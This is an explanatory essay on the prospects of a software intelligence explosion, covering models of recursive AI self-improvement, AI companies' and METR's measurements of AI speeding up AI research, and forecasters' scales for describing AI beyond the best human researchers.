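Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI agents in place of people would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

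But doubling the labour is too small a change to distinguish the answers. By the formula above, twice the labour with the same computing power makes research 38% faster if *ρ* is −0.4, 41% faster if it is zero and 46% faster if it is 0.5. No manager could estimate progress that precisely. With a hundred times the labour, research would go about 4, 10 or 30 times as fast, and managers could distinguish these even with a rough measurement. A company could make a change that large by running a hundred times as many AI agents, though few could increase a project's staff that much.

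The test would also have to cover large models. Teams with small computing budgets could propose improvements, and the company could try the best ones in a frontier training run. If these worked as well there as proposals from teams with large budgets, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would be closer to the truth. If most of them failed, the second estimate would be closer. Ho and Whitfill, who propose similar tests, point out that only a few organisations have enough computing power to run them.

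Even if frontier-sized experiments are essential, a company could run more of them by buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The company would have to use the new chips for experiments instead of larger training runs, and progress would then depend on how fast the chip industry can expand. AI could still improve very quickly compared with other technologies, but this would no longer be a software intelligence explosion.

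### Solomonoff's four years

Even a company with all the chips it wants has to wait for each new system to be ready before that system can contribute to the research. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. The returns model leaves out generation time because it treats efficiency as rising continuously, with every gain speeding up research immediately.

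Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early example in which the generation time is what matters. Human engineers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that AI takes over their work and runs on the computers it is improving. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so it finishes the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. After *n* rounds, the total time is:

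2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 × (1 − ½*ⁿ*) years

However large *n* becomes, this never reaches four years. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years, and computers would become infinitely fast.

After ten rounds, computers would be 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years would remain. The twentieth round would last two minutes. No factory can make and install a new generation of chips in two minutes, so the pattern has to stop before then. Ord also notes that each doubling of computer speed has needed more labour and money than the last, and the example leaves this out.

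### When growth can reach infinity

Ord's theorem states exactly what such a process needs. Let *Tₙ* be the length of round *n* and Δ*Aₙ* the amount it adds to capability. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The round times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … add up without limit.

If the round times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the round times add up to a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish within that total time, and capability passes every level as long as the gains add up without limit.

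| Length of each round | Gain in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years | 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … | Infinite capability within four years |
| 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years | 10, 5, 2.5 … | Infinitely many rounds within four years, but a total gain of no more than 20 |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years | Any finite gain, however large | Finite capability at every date |
| 1 year each | Any finite gain, however large | Finite capability at every date |

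The first and third rows show that the size of the gains matters little for this question, because small and shrinking gains are enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, and enormous gains are not enough if the rounds shorten too slowly.

Rounds of fixed length can still produce growth that is faster than exponential. Suppose every round takes a month, and capability rises by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. With exponential growth, the percentage would be the same every month. After a year, capability is about 310 times its starting level. Even if the pattern continues, capability never becomes infinite, because only twelve rounds fit into each year. In the returns model, by contrast, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at some date.

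Ord warns against using the doubling time to distinguish the two cases. In the thirtieth month of this example, capability quadruples, so it doubles about every two weeks. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, even though each round still takes a month.

For most purposes, a 310-fold gain in a year is just as alarming whether or not the curve would eventually reach infinity. The theorem's more useful implication is that the most extreme growth happens because the rounds keep getting shorter. How short they can get depends in practice on how companies build AI.

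### Training runs and quicker loops

The slowest part of the software loop is usually the main training run. Chan and colleagues report that these runs can take three months or more. If each new model needs such a run, there can be at most four rounds a year, even if the research between runs takes no time. Four rounds would give a 16-fold gain if each model were twice as capable as the last on some measure, and a 10,000-fold gain if each were ten times as capable. Progress could therefore be fast even with three-month rounds, but the previous model would have to do all the research while the next one is in training.

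More efficient algorithms can shorten the runs, and Forethought suggests they could keep speeding up both training and experiments, as they have in the past. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company has to choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better model in the same time. To follow Solomonoff's pattern for ten rounds, it would have to cut a three-month run to about two hours and still produce a better model every time.

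Adding chips speeds up training only up to a point, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that some of the computation always has to happen in sequence. This sets a minimum time for a training run, although nobody knows how far below three months that minimum is.

Companies can also improve an existing model without repeating its main training. They can give it post-training, a usually shorter stage in which it might practise on programming tasks, or redesign the tools and instructions it works with. Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training as a way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how far this can go. An agent may need only seconds to rewrite its own instructions. If repeated changes like these could improve everything that matters for AI research, progress would hardly depend on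 training runs.

Ord expects the gains from the quickest loops to run out, because these loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research and leave the rest the same. When an agent rewrites its instructions, for example, the underlying model becomes no more capable. AIDE², which repeatedly rewrites an AI research agent, fits this expectation, since one of its improved agents was no better than the original program at making further improvements.

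Cunningham and colleagues show how such a loop could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each account for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the total cost falls from 100 to 50.05, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a low limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

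Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times (how long each round takes), particularly for main training runs and for post-training by reinforcement learning. A steady fall in these times would be a warning sign, even if the improvements from one model to the next did not get bigger.

### Acceleration, steady growth and levelling off

Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, the system approaches some limit and levels off.

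To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each round improves software efficiency by 50%. The first round takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month. At the initial pace, efficiency grows 2.25-fold a year. After 17 rounds, or just over four years, the rounds reach their minimum length and efficiency has risen almost a thousandfold. It then grows about 130-fold a year. Without the minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years. The minimum prevents this, but it takes effect only after most of the acceleration has happened.

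Even a one-time speed-up could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

The simplest equation for levelling off comes from the study of populations that run short of food or space. If *A*\* is the highest level that capability can reach and *k* is the growth rate far below it, then:

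growth rate = *k* × (1 − *A* / *A*\*)

At 1% of the limit, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without one. At half the limit, it is half as fast, and at 90% it is a tenth as fast. If a real explosion followed this curve, an observer could learn very little from early measurements about where it would end.

Several limits could end rapid self-improvement. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was unfair from the start, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems such as the weather. A second, lower limit is the most intelligence that the available matter and energy could support. Ord notes that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and that expanding beyond it would be slow.

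The limits of present technology may be far lower. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use a chip much less efficiently than some other kind of program would. Training data could also limit progress, because much of what people know is hard to put into words or depends on their circumstances. A system could then become extremely good at mathematics and programming but remain mediocre at work where it has no good data. Progress might stop before reaching any of these limits, because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

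Ord lists reasons to expect an intelligence explosion to stop before it produces an all-knowing or perfectly rational machine. Two explosions with different starting points could stop at different levels. The limits of a particular technology would last only until somebody found a better one. If the AI systems at that point were good enough to invent a new kind of chip or learning algorithm, rapid growth could begin again after a pause.

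## What AI companies' own research shows so far

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so some kind of feedback loop exists. The figures they publish measure three things: the share of the work AI does, how much it speeds up researchers, and how much it speeds up the improvement of AI itself. People often treat a large number for one of these as evidence of a large number for the others.

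Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing code, and AI then starts writing 80% of that code. If using the AI takes no human time, coding drops from 10 hours to 2, and the researcher finishes a week's work in 32 hours, which is 1.25 times as fast. If directing the AI and checking its code adds 4 hours, the work takes 36 hours, which is only 1.11 times as fast.

The effect on AI progress is smaller still. If labour and computing matter equally for software progress, and the company buys no extra chips for experiments, the higher speed-up of 1.25 makes software improve √1.25, or about 1.12, times as fast. If software supplies half of the improvement in the company's models and larger training runs supply the rest, the models improve only 6% faster, even with AI writing 80% of the company's code.

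### The share of work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, which lets the model edit and run code itself.

Writing code is only part of research, so Chan and colleagues also cite a broader figure from Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI does 26% of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. That gain is modest, but AI's share grew very quickly. The 26% figure depends on what counts as high-level supervision, because a person who only picks the problem and rejects bad results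 may still be doing the hardest part.

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

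The speed-up from a 46% success rate also depends on how long researchers spend checking the agents' work and redoing failed tasks. Suppose they give agents 100 tasks that would take the researchers three hours each, and spend half an hour checking each result. They spend 50 hours checking and 162 hours doing the 54 failed tasks themselves. That makes 212 hours instead of 300, so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast.

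In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. This figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. An agent that spends a night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a better training method. Agents also use a lot of computing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the bills of OpenAI's heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. A chip running an agent cannot run an experiment at the same time, so a company has to choose between them.

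### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still thinks the increase implies a large speed-up. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, the gain from coding agents alone is more than twofold in all the economic models he considers. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. The researcher in the example above gained much less, but wrote no more code than before. If people choose to produce eight times as much code, the extra code is presumably worth something to them.

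The value of code written by AI depends on what the code is for. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites it as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the company presumably did not think it was worth four years of an engineer's time. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it surveyed people who use AI at work, asking separately about gains in speed and in value. Someone who uses AI for many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped may report a large gain in speed but a much smaller one in value.

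In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, employees who voted with emoji in informal polls put the gain from the best internal model at about 12-fold on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

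Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost all their AI tools but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Employees who answer a poll may be thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps most and forget the hours when it makes no difference.

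### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The best evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. The team saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

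METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's test scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
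| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A score that had been rising by 10 points a year would now be rising by about 19. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's other analyses, which change assumptions such as the distribution of task difficulty, mostly fit the data about as well as the main one, so the second row better shows how uncertain the result is. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

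Data on unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before. A single jump no longer fits the data well when the newer internal models are included.

Most of the METR team accepted the overall estimate that the pace had about doubled. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well scores on them reflect what models can do in the real world.

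Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about what might slow research down, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster.

Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above twofold matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports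 that in the private version, the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but called it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

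### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagree about the cause. One told METR that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

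A new training method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seem to have caused it. Human researchers could have produced this kind of acceleration without help from AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. That suggests software progress sped up, but it doesn't show how much of that progress came from AI and how much from people.

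Cotra uses METR's estimate to work out how much AI must be helping researchers. If software accounts for half of all progress, it has to advance three times as fast to double the overall rate, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If it accounts for 80%, 2.25 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her guess to about ten times. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain in the emoji polls.

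In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the objection is that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. He uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

For software progress to triple without extra computing, researchers must get 7.4 times as much done, since 7.4^0.55 is about 3. If research computing also triples, they need to do only three times as much. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once one allows for extra computing. METR's finding about training computing does not settle this, because a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster.

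A software intelligence explosion has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Any part of Anthropic's acceleration that came from additional chips is therefore poor evidence that one would happen, even if the company bought those chips because AI had made its researchers faster.

### Open-ended research and harder problems

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the results carry over to the rest of AI research. Salvaggio argues that the tests behind METR's estimate favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies now train models on such tasks, and models can become much better at them without getting better at the other things that research requires.

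Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the research. They made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Current agents are many copies of one trained model, and he expects them to converge on the same ideas unless something outside the loop supplies variety.

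These objections are compatible with METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks. Many goals in AI research, such as making training cheaper, are also easy to measure. The objections are stronger against the idea that AI could soon run the whole process, because somebody still has to decide which goals are worth pursuing. Anthropic itself says people are still better than AI at choosing goals and at knowing which results to trust.

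Anthropic has some evidence that the gap is closing. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would do next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a poor choice, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. A further limitation is that another copy of Claude judged the suggestions.

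In a larger test, AI agents worked on the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

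Results on measurable tasks also depend on how much work people have already done on them. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In July 2026, METR published a test of AI agents on a program that people had already spent a long time improving. The program came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and the record METR started from was about 86 seconds. Contestants told METR that cutting the time by another 1% takes around 16 hours of work, which costs about $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and compared the 1% improvement with what agents achieved for the same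 amount, including the cost of their experiments.

The result is an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people make equal progress. Agents make more progress on smaller budgets, and people on larger ones. In six runs, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which would buy a 1.2% improvement from people. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in training times. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so they do well at first but then run out of ideas, while people keep finding more.

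METR concluded that agents working alone had not dramatically sped up progress on this problem. Newer models may do better, and people and agents working together may do better than either alone. Even so, a 52-fold gain on one program and a gain of about 1% on another show that judging AI's contribution from problems that still have easy solutions can be misleading.

### Whether the gains sustain themselves

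AI is already speeding up AI research, although it does not match people at everything. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. This partial speedup fits Christiano's view of gradual automation and counts against the idea that self-improvement begins when a machine passes human level.

But a doubling in the pace of progress does not show that the gains sustain themselves. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points a year before AI helped much, and improve by 20 points a year now. If they improve by 40 points next year and 80 the year after, without a matching increase in staff and chips, the feedback is getting stronger. If they keep improving by 20 points a year, AI has doubled the speed of research but has not set off an explosion. Cotra points out that even this steady pace would require AI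 to help more every year, because the remaining ideas get harder to find.

METR had only about a year of data from after the change, too little to tell these cases apart. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search was.

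The data also come from companies that keep hiring people and adding chips. The condition that *r* is above 1 applies to research done entirely by AI on a fixed stock of chips, which no company has tried. A company could come closer by keeping a research project's staff and computing fixed for a year or two and changing only the AI model they use. If each new model sped up the project by more than the one before, even as the problems got harder, that would be much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than the share of the company's code written by AI.

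## Describing AI beyond the best human by the spread of human ability

A self-sustaining loop would take AI past the best human researchers, and forecasters would then need a way to describe how far past them it was. Ordinary tests would no longer help, because every system that answers all the questions correctly gets the same score, even if it could have answered much harder ones. Forecasters can instead estimate how much effective compute will grow, but they can't tell from a figure like "a millionfold" what the new systems could do.

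Some forecasters therefore use the differences between people as a unit. People who have worked in a research group know roughly what changes when its best member takes over a problem from an average one. Forecasters can use that gap to imagine a system as far above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the average. If they estimate how much effective compute it takes to cross one such gap, they can also calculate how many gaps AI will cross.

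### Ranks among many Earths

Greenblatt tried this in the Redwood Research essay that contains the million-researcher calculation. He starts when AI has just taken over a company's research, and guesses that software progress over the following year would raise effective compute by six orders of magnitude. The company could use that gain to run more copies, run them faster or make them more capable. Greenblatt picks one plausible mix, in which each tenfold gain brings three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold rise in rank among human professionals.

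Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th is a 20-fold rise in rank. Greenblatt suggests that such a rise is about equally hard anywhere in the top quarter of a profession. To extend the scale past first place, he imagines more than one Earth, each with its own population. Being the best person across ten Earths counts as a 10-fold rise in rank over being the best on one.

Six tenfold gains multiply the rank by 20⁶, which is 64 million:

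| | When AI takes over the research | After six tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | About 15 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50 times | About 190 times |
| Rank in AI research | 10th best human | Best of 6.4 million Earths |
| Rank in similar professions | 100th best human | Best of 640,000 Earths |

Greenblatt rounds the copies to 20 million and the speed to 200 times, which makes the equivalent of 4 billion workers.

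### The same gains in standard deviations

Greenblatt prefers another version, which replaces the 20-fold rise in rank with a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations and leaves the copies and the speed as they were. He assumes that ability within a profession follows a normal distribution. In a profession of 2 million people, the positions are then:

| Standard deviations above the median | Position |
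|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | About 320,000th |
| 2 | About 45,000th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | Best of about 2 Earths |
| 6 | Best of about 500 Earths |
| 7 | Best of about 400,000 Earths |

The best person in the profession is therefore just under 5 standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt's AI starts half a standard deviation below the best humans in AI research and one below them in other research. Six tenfold gains, at 1.2 standard deviations each, add 7.2, so the AI ends up 6 to 7 above the best humans, or more than 11 above the median. He thinks human ability probably reaches its limit between 7 and 9 standard deviations above the median, at least without aggressive genetic engineering. If so, no human population, however large, would include someone as able as this AI.

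He gets a similar answer by counting years of progress. Suppose that AI took two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, and that the first year of full automation brings as much progress as five ordinary years. In that year, AI would advance by 2.5 times the gap between the median researcher and the best few. If the median researcher is 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field and the best few are 4.5 above it, the gap is 3 standard deviations, so AI would advance by 7.5 standard deviations.

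This method can easily count the same acceleration twice. If AI crossed the first gap in one year while already progressing at three times the ordinary rate, the gap equals three years of progress at the ordinary rate. Five years at that ordinary rate would then cross only 1.7 gaps, or about 5 standard deviations.

### Where the rate comes from

The rate of 1.2 comes mainly from language models. Greenblatt looked up how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked among the people who take various American exams and converted the percentiles to standard deviations. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 standard deviations on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the university admission test (SAT), 1.0 and 1.4 on the mathematical and verbal parts of the graduate admission test (GRE), and 1.9 on a school calculus exam. The average lead was 1.2. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5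 orders of magnitude more, so the gain for each tenfold increase was between 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations.

Competition results show about the same rate. OpenAI's models o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the one before, both on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and on a mathematics contest for American school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computing as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large.

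Comparisons of human brains suggest a much higher rate. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or about 12% larger, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on intelligence tests. It takes about 20 increases of 12% to make a brain ten times as large, so at that rate such a brain would score about 6 standard deviations higher. However, a neural network ten times as large usually needs about ten times as much training data too, and so a hundred times as much computing. A tenfold gain in computing would then bring only 3 standard deviations. Even this may be too high, because brain size may not cause all of the difference in scores. Ageing and harmful mutations can shrink the brain and also impair it in other ways.

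AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, also improved quickly, going from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for a little less than three times the computation, or about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. He warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and thinks the rate might be nearer 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase if the program could not search through possible moves while playing.

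He gives the language models the most weight, since automated research would at first continue their trend, and raises his estimate slightly because of the other evidence. He describes the result as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". At 1 standard deviation per gain, the six gains would add 6 standard deviations, and at 3 they would add 18. Only the AlphaGo Zero comparison includes a system that passed the best human, and it covers a single game.

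### Why the two versions part ways

The two versions agree about the upper part of an ordinary profession. A system that starts 1.5 standard deviations above the median and gains 1.2 more improves its rank about 20-fold. But further up a normal distribution, people thin out more quickly, so the same gain improves rank by a larger factor. Going from 1 to 2 standard deviations improves rank 7-fold, from 3 to 4 improves it 43-fold, and from 6 to 7 improves it about 770-fold. A system that starts at 4 standard deviations or higher and gains 1.2 therefore improves its rank more than 300-fold.

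If *x* is the number of tenfold gains and *a* is a constant that need not be the same in both versions, the share of people who are still better than the AI is roughly:

rank version: 10^(−*ax*)

standard deviation version: 10^(−(*ax*)²)

The square makes little difference at first but a large one later. On the normal curve, the best person among the populations of 640,000 Earths is about 7 standard deviations above the median. After six gains, the rank version therefore puts the system about 2 standard deviations above the best human, while the other version puts it about 6 above.

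Greenblatt expects the rank version to be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI has historically crossed that part more slowly than the standard deviation version predicts. Above the human range, he thinks the rank version predicts progress that is too slow, again using Go as his example. The best Go program that anyone could now build with a very large training run would have perhaps 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human. He is confident that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank version, 3 orders of magnitude would only make it equal to the best player from 8,000 Earths, and 6 would make it equal to the best from 64 million.

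With eight gains, however, the rank version gives 26 billion Earths, so the example counts against that version only if the true number of gains is lower or if no human player could win, no matter how many Earths we drew from. The second is quite likely, since there must be some limit to how well a human brain can play Go. But then the normal curve no longer describes real or possible people either. Greenblatt accepts this and treats the curve as a way to extend whatever makes some people better than others beyond what any person could reach.

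### Twice the gap between the median and the best

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of how AI might automate AI research, uses gaps in human ability to define milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human researcher at the AI company and can take over all the research. A "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

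To turn this into a number, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing endless researchers from whatever process produced the real ones, for instance on parallel Earths. The percentage of them that the AI outperforms gives its place on a normal curve, *s*, in standard deviations. A superintelligent AI researcher then satisfies:

*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median))

If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 6 above the best researcher, which is 9 above the median.

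The result depends on which group's median is used. A company's median researcher is well above the median of the field, so the gap between the median and the best researcher within the company is fairly small. On the scale of the whole field, Greenblatt puts the company's median researcher at 1.5 and its best at 4.5, so a superintelligent AI researcher would be at 10.5. His system would pass that level in AI research after six tenfold gains, when it reached 11.7. The threshold for superintelligence is based on the median of a whole profession. In a profession of 2 million, where the best person is at about 5, that threshold is 15, and the system would still need about three more tenfold gains to reach it.

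In a profession of 200 people, the best person is about 2.6 standard deviations above the median, so the threshold would fall below 8. An AI could then count as superintelligent at repairing harpsichords but only as very good at accountancy, because there are more accountants. To avoid this, the AI Futures Project compares the AI with the median that each profession would have if everyone who took the SAT had trained for it.

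### What better research taste is worth

A position on a curve says nothing about how much faster research would go, so the model also needs a value for each step. Once AI does all the coding, the number of experiments depends mainly on the company's chips, and further progress comes largely from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model's central assumption has been that a researcher about 3 standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher does, and that every further 3 standard deviations multiply the value by 3.7 again:

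taste = 3.7^(*s*/3)

| Position | Standard deviations above the median | Value of each experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 0 | 1 |
| Best researcher | 3 | 3.7 |
| One gap above the best | 6 | 13.7 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 9 | 50.7 |

A company would learn as much from 100 experiments chosen by such a system as from about 5,000 chosen by the median researcher. The first step in the table rests on some evidence about people, but the other two assume that the pattern continues. The model also caps taste, which makes the later gains somewhat smaller than the formula implies.

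Small changes to the 3.7 multiplier greatly affect the result. In the model's median case in 2025, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research would take about 20% longer than the one before. If the multiplier were about 5.3 and everything else stayed the same, each doubling would take the same time. With a higher multiplier, each would take less time than the one before.

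Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, has since raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo was already using 4, and a third forecaster uses 4.35. A system at 9 standard deviations would be 64 times as good as the median researcher with an estimate of 4, and 82 times as good with 4.35. Lifland made the change because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its early results, Anthropic's Opus 5 was level with human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

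### A survey of eight people

The evidence about people comes largely from a small survey. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) started by asking eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. They had guessed 4 times, and the median answer was 6.25. For the choice of experiments alone, the median answer was 3.25.

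A real company already has some excellent researchers, so raising everyone to the level of the best would bring less than the full 6.25-fold gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the company's present mix of researchers was already halfway to that gain. Because gains multiply, the remaining half is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5-fold.

| Multiple | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 6.25 | A company where everyone equals the best researcher with one where everyone equals the median |
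| 3.25 | The same two companies, counting only how well they choose experiments |
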